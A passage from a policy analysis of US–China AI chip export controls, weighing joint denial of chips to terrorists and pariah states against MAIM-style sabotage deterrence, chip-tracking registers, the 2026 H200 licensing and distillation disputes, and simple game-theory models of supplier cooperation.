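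Hendrycks and colleagues do not clearly separate denying chips to rogue actors from restricting China. In their smuggling example, a facility in Singapore diverts chips, which is illegal only because American law restricts China, and no terrorist is involved. They also expect a nation's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, and they suggest that superpowers compete in making them. If they are right, Beijing has good reason to see a system for tracking American chips as a weapon in that competition.

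### Can one tracking system serve only one aim?

A tracking system records where each chip is and who holds it. A government keeps a list of who may have the chips, and officials can change that list without altering the hardware. Washington could in principle permit sales to China and use the same inspections and location checks to look for chips in North Korea.

A detection system good enough to catch rogue actors will also catch Chinese companies that buy chips illegally. An inspector who finds 300 chips missing from a warehouse in Singapore doesn't know where they went. Investigators have to trace the shipment to learn whether the buyer was a Chinese internet company or a North Korean front. If it was the Chinese company, American officials can't simply ignore the sale as long as American law forbids it.

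The restrictions on China may also make rogue actors harder to find. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 shipments in a year, 990 to Chinese companies and 10 to rogue actors, and investigators can trace only 100. If they choose at random, they will find one of the ten rogue shipments on average. If Chinese companies could buy legally and 90% of their smuggling stopped, about 109 shipments would remain, and the same investigators would find about nine of the ten. These numbers are invented, and real investigators follow tips instead of choosing at random. But the large smuggling cases known so far all concern China, so a rogue buyer can hide among many other smuggled shipments.

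Legal sales would have this effect only if they included the chips that Chinese companies most want, because permission to buy older chips wouldn't remove the demand for better ones. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed it to sell to China. An export lawyer told the outlet that some of this training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

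Beijing would also have to trust that the list of forbidden buyers would not change. If chips needed a fresh American permit every month, Washington could cut off a Chinese bank as easily as a terrorist group, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. A system that only reported the chips' locations would be less threatening, because China could keep using them whatever Washington decided.

### The H20 dispute

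China's government objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip.

According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said it summoned Nvidia because American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking and location features, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked the summons to Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, which it said was meant to curb Chinese access to American chips. Nvidia told the Associated Press, in a report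 carried by Fortune (2025), that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

The regulator gave no technical findings about the H20, so its statement is weak evidence that the chip contained a backdoor. The statement is more useful as a sign of how Beijing would react to the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Those controls include location checks and remote shutdown, which are roughly the features the regulator accused Nvidia of hiding. Nvidia could not honestly repeat its denial about a chip that had them.

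Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they told the largest ones to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Security was probably not their only motive. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. Beijing has since let some big internet companies import limited numbers of Nvidia chips. Protection for domestic chipmakers explains this better than fear of sabotage does, because officials who believed the chips were dangerous would presumably have kept them out of those companies too.

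Still, a protectionist government can also be suspicious, and Beijing and Washington each already treat connected technology from the other as a possible means of attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes how China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Xiao also lists American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. A chip that reports its location to a foreign company would obviously raise similar fears.

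### American controls in 2026

Washington began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would normally refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

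An exporter had to meet a list of conditions. The table groups the main ones by the aim each seems to serve, though the rule itself doesn't group them this way.

| Condition for selling to China | Main aim |
|---|---|
| The chip's performance and memory speed are below set limits | Keep China behind the United States |
| Total shipments to China are at most half of those to American customers | Keep China behind the United States |
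| The sale delays no American orders | Protect American buyers |
| An independent American laboratory tests samples before export | Confirm that the chip is no better than the licence allows |
| The buyer screens remote users and keeps out unauthorised ones | Deny chips to any banned user |
| The exporter lists remote users linked to China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and four other places | Watch both China and pariah states |

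The screening condition resembles joint denial on a small scale. To get H200s, a Chinese company had to show that it would deny access to prohibited users, who could include terrorists and North Korean front companies. Wanting the chips gave the company a reason to comply without a treaty between the two governments. But Washington can impose such a condition only on companies it allows to buy the chips, and only while Beijing lets them import.

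Few H200 chips had reached China by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler does not seem to have caused the delay, as The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve sales faster. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the obstacle on the Chinese side. Beijing had introduced its own import licences, and although American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

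By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. With 10,000 chips, the illustrative training run that took 52 days on 100,000 chips would take about 17 months.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Her figure is difficult to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000, so Nvidia had perhaps not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales.

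The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access. The rule aims to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Those countries are the more than 20 under an American arms embargo, so the same list covers China, North Korea, Iran and Sudan.

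The details of the rule fit China much better than they fit the rest of the list. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule covers "significant" computing power, which starts above 12 million on a measure of chip performance. An H200 scores roughly 15,800 on that measure, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. A Chinese AI developer would quickly exceed it, but a group running 1,000 hacking agents might need only 17 to 170 chips, so the rule would not cover it even if it disclosed an address in Tehran.

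Washington also put China first when it chose which controls to keep. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Throughout, exporters still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May. The Diffusion Rule was the part of Washington's controls closest to a worldwide register, which a search for rogue actors needs because a terrorist's front company could be in any country.

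### The distillation accusations

In September 2026 the dispute spread from chips to models. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can take much less computing power than the stronger model's developer used. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

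According to CyberScoop, the advisory described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. That claim is hard to judge from the volume of data. Ten billion tokens would be one ten-thousandth of the 100 trillion in the illustrative training run, so the companies' models must have learned mostly from other material. But training on a leading model's answers can improve reasoning and programming far more efficiently than training on ordinary text, and a small amount may make a large difference late in training.

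China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation was a common and neutral technique, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington wanted to monopolize computing power and data. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the companies, but said China was still willing to hold the AI talks the two presidents had agreed to. In October Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and the ministry objected again, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

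Part of this dispute concerns a danger to both countries. A model trained by distillation can learn its teacher model's skills without learning to refuse harmful requests, and several of the accused companies publish their weights, so terrorists could download the result. The two governments could discuss which skills no one should release in open-weight models. But the American agencies described a campaign against American companies, the Chinese ministry responded to an accusation of theft, and neither side said much about what third parties might do with the models.

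### A second supplier

China is less self-sufficient in AI chips than the Soviet Union was in nuclear material. Its companies still want American-designed chips, while its government limits imports and builds up domestic manufacturers.

In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce no more than 200,000 of them that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 were three times that number. Huawei announced in September 2025 that a chip planned for early 2026 would perform about a thousand trillion low-precision operations per second, roughly half the H200's peak. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity. The Huawei figures are more than a year old or describe plans, and production has probably grown since. In August 2026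 James described Chinese-made chips as having cornered their home market.

A second supplier gives a rogue buyer another chance to get chips. Suppose American controls stop a purchase with probability *a* and Chinese controls stop one with probability *c*. If the two are independent, a buyer who tries both supply chains gets nothing with probability *a* × *c*.

| American controls (*a*) | Chinese controls (*c*) | Chance that the buyer gets nothing |
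|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

If China stops nobody, Washington gains nothing by improving its own controls from 90% to 99% effective. Chinese participation helps more as Washington's controls improve. If China raises its controls from zero to 50% effective, the chance of stopping the buyer rises by 25 percentage points when American controls are mediocre and by 45 when they are good.

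The calculation assumes that a Chinese seller has chips to spare. While Chinese companies are short of chips, the shortage probably does more than any Chinese export rule would to keep chips from foreign buyers. But it protects much less against small purchases. A pariah state that wanted 5,000 chips would have needed 2.5% of Huawei's maximum output for 2025, while the 16 chips in the fine-tuning example would have been less than 0.01%. The lower quality of Chinese chips doesn't help much either, since a small group can run an existing model on slower chips.

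Washington has also tried to limit Chinese chip exports, using the risk of sanctions to discourage other countries from relying on Huawei's Ascend chips, as Chan notes in his interview with Hass. This may keep some chips out of circulation for now, but it deters ordinary customers much more than North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions. The November rule may instead encourage Chinese exports. Technopolis News expects it to push some foreign data centres with Chinese customers towards Nvidia's competitors, and cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. If Chinese chipmakers won even a modest part of that business, they would have more money to expand and a reason to export.

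A self-sufficient China would be harder to restrict but might be easier to work with. Once it exported AI chips in quantity, it would have its own chips to withhold from rogue actors, just as the Soviet Union had its own nuclear exports to withhold during the nuclear suppliers' talks. But its companies would then also lose sales by refusing customers.

### Do restrictions on China rule out joint denial?

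Chinese officials say that the American restrictions damage cooperation. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson on 17 November called the remote access rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying one country's laws inside others. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and again threatened countermeasures. Xiao argues more narrowly that talks on AI need a minimum of mutual confidence, and that governments could help by avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

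Chan takes the opposite view in the interview he and Hass published before the May summit. He argues that the two countries can compete vigorously while sharing limited information about attempted misuse and setting up an emergency hotline, and that neither measure requires broad trust. He expected Xi to seek a limit on how far American restrictions would go, without demanding an end to them.

Official protests are weak evidence for the Chinese position, since any government would complain about such rules in the hope of concessions. The H20 dispute is stronger evidence, because Beijing acted on its complaint and treated a tracking proposal as hostile while it was still a bill. Incentives also support the Chinese position, since a Chinese company that depends on smuggled chips will hide them from any register, and its government has little reason to expose it.

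Events in 2026 give Chan's view some support. A day after the distillation advisory, China's commerce ministry was still offering to talk. Xiao criticises the American restrictions but calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. And when Washington loosened its controls on the H200 in January, Beijing restricted imports, which suggests that China would be building its own chips whatever the United States did. But the H200 offer was a poor test of what real openness would achieve. It excluded Nvidia's best chips and came with a 25% American tariff, and three years of tighter controls had already shown Beijing that the supply could stop.

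Separate rules for rogue actors and for China look workable for cooperation on the misuse of models, which doesn't depend on who owns the chips, and the two governments' AI talks in 2026 left chip controls out. Separate rules would be much harder to apply to the chips themselves, because the same inspectors, firmware and records would enforce both sets. China would have to accept the means of enforcing an embargo against itself in exchange for a promise about how Washington would use them. That promise would be easier to believe if the rules on rogue actors had their own list of forbidden buyers, as the nuclear suppliers' rules were separate from CoCom's Cold War export controls.

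The two governments would then have to agree on who belonged on that list. Washington's January rule singles out users linked to Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, all of which have friendly relations with Beijing. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at China's main AI conference in July called for cooperation against terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks, none of which are governments. A list limited to such groups would be easiest for China to accept, but it would leave out the pariah states, against which chip controls work best.

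## Do sabotage threats and joint denial help or undermine each other?

If Washington and Beijing agreed on which buyers to refuse, they would be policing those buyers together while preparing to attack each other's data centres. Some of the work would serve both aims, since finding terrorists' chips and finding a rival's secret project both begin with counting chips. But the two powers would have to share information and repair weaknesses in their security to stop terrorists, even though threatening each other depends on hiding information and leaving some weaknesses open.

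### What a chip count adds to deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think a clear escalation ladder has little value if "rogue regimes or extremist factions" hold large stocks of chips, because MAIM works only on actors who respond rationally to threats. Having fewer large holders also reduces the number of pairs of rivals that each need their own understanding about redlines. Two holders make one pair, five make ten, and ten make 45. Only governments able to collect thousands of chips affect this count, so a terrorist cell with 16 chips doesn't change it.

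Chip records would also make secret projects harder. Barnett and Scher call the time a country would need to carry out a forbidden AI project its "breakout time", and they think a secret data centre would become much less likely if world powers tracked every AI chip. Suppose the two powers track 5 million chips and a secret training run needs 125 million chip-hours, as in the earlier illustration. If 1% of the chips are missing, whoever has them could finish the run in 104 days. If 0.1% are missing, the run would take almost three years, which gives spies time to find it. To notice the 16 chips that a terrorist cell might want, officials would have to account for all but one chip in about 300,000. Records good enough to steady deterrence are therefore much easier to produce than records good enough to find terrorists. The records would help deterrence less if a country could make a dangerous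 model by improving an existing one, which takes far fewer chips.

The United States doesn't have such records yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but the controls themselves don't give them a way to do either.

The threat of sabotage might help persuade states to keep records of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to give states leverage to demand inspections, partly to prevent attacks on data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states won't rush to adopt verification without a strong reason, which deterrence supplies. An inspector who counts chips to judge the size of a project will also learn whether any have gone missing.

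Inspectors admitted under threat of sabotage would visit the largest data centres. Rogue buyers are more likely to get chips from resellers, warehouses and small cloud companies, and no government could credibly threaten to sabotage a warehouse to see its stock list. Sabotage threats therefore provide the least leverage in the places that matter most for denial. A government that admits inspectors under threat also has a strong incentive to show them as little as possible.

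### A register that is also a list of targets

An air force could find chips using the same records that inspectors would use. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this problem in ordinary arms control, where a state that wants to prove it has no forbidden weapons at its bases must reveal where the bases are. Vaynman (2017) argued in *Is the U.S. about to 'cheat' on the Iran nuclear deal?* that visiting every Iranian military site would make inspectors surer that no nuclear work was going on, but would also give them a list of targets. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes even when it had nothing to hide.

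An article in War on the Rocks applies this to AI and adds a difficulty. Some arms control agreements depended on both sides accepting rough parity and mutual vulnerability, but two countries that each hope for a lasting monopoly may not accept either.

The objection is weak for the largest data centres, because satellites can already find them and the MAIM proposal requires them to stay exposed. A register would reveal more about small and reserve sites, where a country might resume training after an attack. It might also list each site's chip type and firmware version, which a hacker needs more than the address. Many data centres serve banks, hospitals or armed forces as well as AI developers, so a register meant to keep chips from terrorists would also be useful to an attacker in a war over Taiwan.

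The danger depends on how much detail the two powers share. Location checks by signal timing are too imprecise to guide a missile. Each power could keep its full register at home and give the other only totals and an unalterable encrypted copy of every entry. Inspectors would choose entries at random, and the register's owner would decrypt only those. As with checks on the chips themselves, a sample of 300 would probably reveal a false entry if 1% were false. If the register had 100,000 entries, the inspectors would see only 0.3% of them.

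These random checks test the entries on the list, but they can't find chips that the owner left off it. To find those, inspectors would have to compare the totals with manufacturers' sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler registry, in which owners tell a central regulator where their chips are and every sale updates the record. That would catch more omissions, but it would put the whole list in one place, making it a target for foreign spies and for thieves looking for poorly guarded warehouses.

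Hendrycks and colleagues also propose AI inspectors that would examine code and commands on site and report only whether the owner had complied. They call the idea speculative. Each side would need to trust the inspecting AI, which could contain spyware.

Chips that can turn themselves off create a sharper conflict between sabotage threats and joint denial. The example escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes cyberattacks that make AI chips fail more often, and the firmware updates that would add location checks are an obvious route for such an attack. Whoever issued the chips' operating permits could also halt a rival's project. Barnett and Scher list verifying that on-chip controls contain no backdoors as an open problem for a coalition. If Washington openly planned to sabotage Chinese projects, a Chinese engineer would have good reason to strip the tracking firmware from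 an American chip, which would then disappear from the records meant to keep it from terrorists.

### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Barnett and Scher pointed out that AI companies would have to keep out terrorists while staying vulnerable to a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues roughly accept this standard, and want developers to defend against well-resourced terrorist organisations and employees who might leak a model out of conviction, but not against the most capable states. They say that defending against those states could take years to achieve and would drive away foreign researchers. They also think that publicly releasing a dangerous model could be far worse than a rival power stealing it, because a released model stays available to terrorists permanently.

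Their answer works best if companies treat theft and disruption as separate problems. A company could guard its weights closely and still leave its project open to monitoring and sabotage. A terrorist wants a copy of the model, but a rival government can learn a lot about a project's progress from messages and test results, and it can attack the power supply or cooling to stop the project. Under the limit on outgoing traffic in the earlier example, copying the weights would take three months, but sending a one-megabyte report would take eight seconds. The limit would also do nothing to protect the cooling pumps.

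That would make it harder to steal model weights, which is one of the acts on the proposed escalation ladder. It would also help joint denial, because terrorists could get a stolen model from a thief whose own computers are poorly secured.

Software flaws are a harder problem, because a state that collects them to threaten its rival leaves AI companies, including those at home that use the same software, open to attack by terrorists and pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measuring deterrence by the number of critical "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's maker, that could disable a major AI project. They write that a single zero-day in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is all a spy needs at most AI companies. But anyone who finds a flaw can use it. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool taken from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.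 Weeks later somebody used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

Terrorists may also be catching up with states. In the Brookings collection, Chan writes that small groups without expertise may now be able to acquire capabilities once limited to sophisticated armed forces. If he is right, a company that keeps pace with terrorists will gradually build defences that keep out many states too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with Rendall and colleagues' article, argues that if leading AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

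The standard that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is therefore usable, especially for protecting weights, while terrorists are much weaker hackers than states. Once AI has made hacking easy, the standard offers no stable level of security to aim for.

### Attacks by a third party

Chan describes another danger, that a non-state group might attack one country and frame another for it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that advanced AI could help third parties deceive governments during a crisis. MAIM would help anyone who wanted the United States and China to fight, because each government would already expect covert sabotage from the other.

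Suppose American officials think there is a 1% chance each year that China will sabotage an American data centre, and a 1% chance that a third party will. If an attack comes and the evidence is unclear, they should consider both equally likely to be responsible. Now suppose both powers announce sabotage policies, and the officials raise their estimate for China to 9%. The same attack with the same evidence would look 90% likely to be Chinese. These numbers are made up, but any policy that makes sabotage by a rival more likely also makes it easier for a third party to pass off its own attack as the rival's.

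Joint denial would help to the extent that it made third-party attacks rarer, but it would mainly reduce attacks that need a lot of computing power, and a small group can run a damaging hacking campaign without much. Accidents cause the same confusion as third-party attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. It also means a government watching for sabotage could mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

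Chan recommends an emergency communication channel so that the two governments can establish who was responsible before a crisis escalates. But a government that practises covert sabotage would be expected to deny it, so an honest denial would carry little weight. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require attribution. That may be true for discouraging an AI project, but anonymous sabotage also lets a third party start a fight between the powers.

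As a remedy, each government could promise to admit its own sabotage privately within about a day, so that silence would suggest someone else was responsible. Keeping the admission private would still let the victim avoid public pressure to retaliate. But the attacker would have to give up hope of never being caught, and neither government could rely much on the promise until each had kept it at least once.

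### What the two sides could still tell each other

Chan also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, including their prompts and patterns of behaviour. Preparing for sabotage would limit what they shared. For example, American investigators might find terrorists exploiting a previously unknown flaw in cooling software that Chinese data centres also use. If the United States warned China, China could repair the flaw, and the United States would lose a way to sabotage those data centres. China could also use the flaw against American data centres that had not yet repaired it.

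Catching chip smugglers mostly takes information such as suspects' names, bank accounts and the addresses of front companies. Investigators would have less reason to withhold these details, so cooperation against smuggling could survive sabotage threats better than cooperation against hacking.

Two other contributors to the Brookings collection differ on how much rivalry such cooperation can withstand. Zheng Lefeng considers it easier than military or economic cooperation because it aims to restrict non-state actors, not to hold back either country's AI development. Under MAIM, the two countries would also be trying to hold back each other's AI development. Michael O'Hanlon thinks joint efforts are likely to succeed only if the major powers act with shared purpose "rather than deploying advanced technologies against one another."

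The Cold War is evidence against the strongest form of O'Hanlon's view, since Moscow warned Washington about South Africa's test site while the two sides aimed missiles at each other. But that warning put at risk, at most, a Soviet spy in a third country, whereas a warning about a software flaw might disarm a weapon that the sender intended to use against its rival.

### A game with two suppliers

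A simple game with illustrative numbers helps show when rivals will both refuse to sell. The United States and China each decide whether to sell chips to a third party. A sale earns the seller 2. Once the third party has chips, each power suffers a harm of 5, whether one or both sold. Each cell lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China withholds | China sells |
|---|---|---|
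| **United States withholds** | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
| **United States sells** | −3, −5 | −3, −3 |

Each power does better by matching the other's choice. If China withholds chips, the United States does better by withholding (0) than by selling (−3). If China sells, the harm is already done, and the United States does better by selling too (−3) than by withholding (−5). Joint withholding can therefore last, but so can joint selling, and each power's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

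If a power thinks the other will withhold with probability *q*, withholding gives it −5 × (1 − *q*) on average, while selling always gives it −3. Withholding is therefore better if the power thinks the other is more than 40% likely to withhold.

Now suppose that a power that sells alone also gains 4 from the harm its sale does to its rival, perhaps because the rival has to spend money and attention on the new threat. If both sell, neither gets this gain, because neither has put the other at a disadvantage. A lone seller now gets 2 − 5 + 4 = +1, which is more than the 0 it would get if both withheld. Selling is the better choice whatever the other power does, so joint denial fails and both end up with −3, even though both would have preferred to withhold together.

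*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models whether two states would pause work on superintelligence and finds a similar divide. When the states fear losing control of it enough, both prefer a joint pause, and the obstacle is that each fears pausing alone. When they fear the rival's lead more than losing control, both race. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. The model concerns a moratorium, not chip sales, but in both cases an agreement that would otherwise need only trust becomes unworkable if the states value beating each other enough.

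Suppose a seller earns *b*, suffers harm *h*, and, when it sells alone, gains *r* from the harm to its rival. In general, joint withholding can last only if *h* is greater than *b* + *r* for each power. The confidence each needs in the other is then *b* / (*h* − *r*).

| Gain from the rival's harm (*r*) | Lone seller's result | Confidence in the rival needed to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | More than 40% |
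| 1 | −2 | More than 50% |
| 2 | −1 | More than 67% |
| 3 | 0 | Even certainty gives no reason to prefer withholding |
| 4 | +1 | No confidence is enough |

Hostility therefore undermines joint denial well before it makes selling chips profitable. At *r* = 2, both powers still want joint denial, but each needs much more trust in the other and probably has less.

### Would sabotage threats raise the gain or the harm?

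The history of nuclear assistance gives reason to take *r* seriously. In *Exporting the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states were more likely to provide sensitive nuclear help when it would constrain an enemy, and less likely when it would threaten the state providing it. This challenged the common view that states helped mainly for money. MAIM would probably increase *r*, because a government that sees its rival's AI as a threat to its own survival gains from anything that drains the rival's resources.

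But MAIM could also increase *h*, the harm from a sale. If a third party used its chips for an attack that each power blamed on the other, the two powers might clash. Suppose a sale brings a 10% chance of a clash that would do 20 units of harm to each power. Then *h* rises from 5 to 7, and a lone seller with an extra gain of 4 now gets 2 − 7 + 4 = −1. Joint withholding can again last if each power is more than 67% confident in the other. This resembles Nuti's account of the Cold War, in which deterrence led to denial. The added danger helps only if leaders consider it when deciding whether to sell.

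Evidence from the nuclear trade suggests that rivalry more often weakens denial. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that great powers restrain suppliers less well as their security rivalry intensifies, which lets buyers play suppliers off against one another. She counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when she considers the superpowers' rivalry most bitter, and two more between 1975 and 1990. Between 1991 and 2014, one country acquired them and another gave them up.

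The pattern fits her theory but is not strong evidence for it. The first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, so the superpowers could have stopped only five. They also negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the period she describes as the least cooperative, and the treaty may have taken years to work.

### What verification and penalties would change

In the original game, where selling alone gives −3, verification could be enough. Each power wants to withhold if the other does, so it only needs to see that the other is withholding. With the extra gain of 4, verification is not enough, because each power would sell even if it were certain that the other would not.

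A penalty could restore joint denial. If a power detects a secret sale with probability *d* and can then impose a penalty *P*, withholding chips is the better choice when *h* + *dP* is greater than *b* + *r*. In the example, *dP* has to exceed 1, so a penalty of 4 would be enough if the chance of detection were above 25%, and a penalty of 2 would be enough if it were above 50%.

The penalty for cheating could be the end of cooperation. Suppose each power decides every year whether to sell chips secretly, and one secret sale leads both to sell from then on. The cheater gains 1 now and loses 3 in every later year. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the relationship has more than a 25% chance of lasting from each year to the next. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the rivalry soon may doubt that there will be many later years. If MAIM did postpone that moment, it would give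 both powers more reason to keep denying chips to rogue actors.

Sabotaging the seller's own AI projects would be a poor penalty. Few people would believe that a government would risk war over a few thousand chips, and the threat would add another redline to a system whose redlines are already unclear. Sabotaging the buyer's data centre would be more proportionate. Barnett and Scher mention American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme as a precedent. But if the buyer were the seller's ally, that too could widen the conflict.

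*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says shared export controls are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break them. In the game, this is because the harm from a sale can't be undone, so discovering it afterwards is too late. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to catch sales earlier by requiring a central body to authorise every transfer of AI chips.

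*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests an alternative to refusing every sale. Chips sold outside an agreement could contain mechanisms that verify that their owners use them only for permitted purposes. If these mechanisms cut the harm of a sale from 5 to 1, either power could earn 2 from it at little risk to anyone. But the buyer would have to accept the mechanisms, and both powers would have to believe that neither had built in a secret way around them.

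### A common enemy and a friendly pariah

Joint denial is easy in this game when the rogue actor is a terrorist group that threatens both powers. The group would buy little, since 16 chips at $30,000 each cost $480,000, and neither power gains much from arming a group that might attack it next. If *b* is 0.1, *h* is 5 and *r* is zero, each power needs to be only 2% confident that the other will withhold chips to do the same. Sabotage threats between the powers would hardly change that.

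In practice, neither power would knowingly sell to such a group. Chips would reach it through resellers and careless checks, so each power must decide how much to spend on enforcement, and the value of that spending depends on how well the other enforces its own controls. Suppose China could pay 1 for controls that stop half of the group's attempts to buy Chinese chips. If American controls stop 90% of attempts, China's spending raises the chance that the group gets nothing by 45 percentage points, which is worth 2.25 when the harm is 5. If American controls stop only 10%, the same spending raises the chance by 5 points and is worth 0.25, so China would not pay. Regular evidence of American enforcement would therefore do more to secure China's help than a joint declaration against terrorism.

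If the group threatened only one of the powers, the other would have less to fear from it and might welcome the trouble it caused. Frazier raised this possibility about militants in the Middle East.

North Korea is much harder because it is friendly to China. It would buy far more chips than a terrorist cell, it mainly threatens the United States and American allies, and it ties down American forces. If China's *b* were 2, its *h* 3 and its *r* 2, China would gain 1 by selling alone. The United States would suffer the full harm of 5 and, unlike the seller in the original game, would not respond by also selling chips to North Korea. The United States made a similar choice over Pakistan's nuclear programme during the Cold War.

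Two of Kroenig's findings, summarised in Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets?*, point in opposite directions on whether China would help North Korea. The more powerful a state is compared with the country seeking nuclear help, the less likely it is to help, because it doesn't want to limit its own freedom to use force. China is far more powerful than North Korea. But states are also more likely to help countries with which they share an enemy. To get China to withhold AI chips, the United States would need a penalty large enough to cancel China's gain from helping, or would have to persuade Beijing that a North Korea with advanced AI could drag China into a war.

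Successful denial would create a further danger with such a state. MAIM restrains governments partly by putting their own AI projects at risk, so it restrains a country less if that country has no large project to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Chip controls would keep a pariah state's programme weak, and better security at AI companies would make models harder to steal, so both could push it towards war.

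## Does China share the aim, and what have the two governments done together?

China's government says it wants to stop people, including terrorists and criminals, from misusing AI. But in its published accounts of the 2026 talks with Washington, it does not offer to withhold chips from anyone. The two governments agreed that year to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they left chip export controls out of the talks.

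### A common interest in stopping misuse

Xiao recounts that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at China's main AI conference in July 2026 to safety and urged countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry summary of Xi's visit to the White House that September. According to the summary, Xi told Trump that their countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI."

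These phrases don't specify whose misuse Beijing means. A Chinese official could apply them to terrorists, to American spies, or to companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. The chair's statement from the July conference is clearer because it names terrorists and criminal networks.

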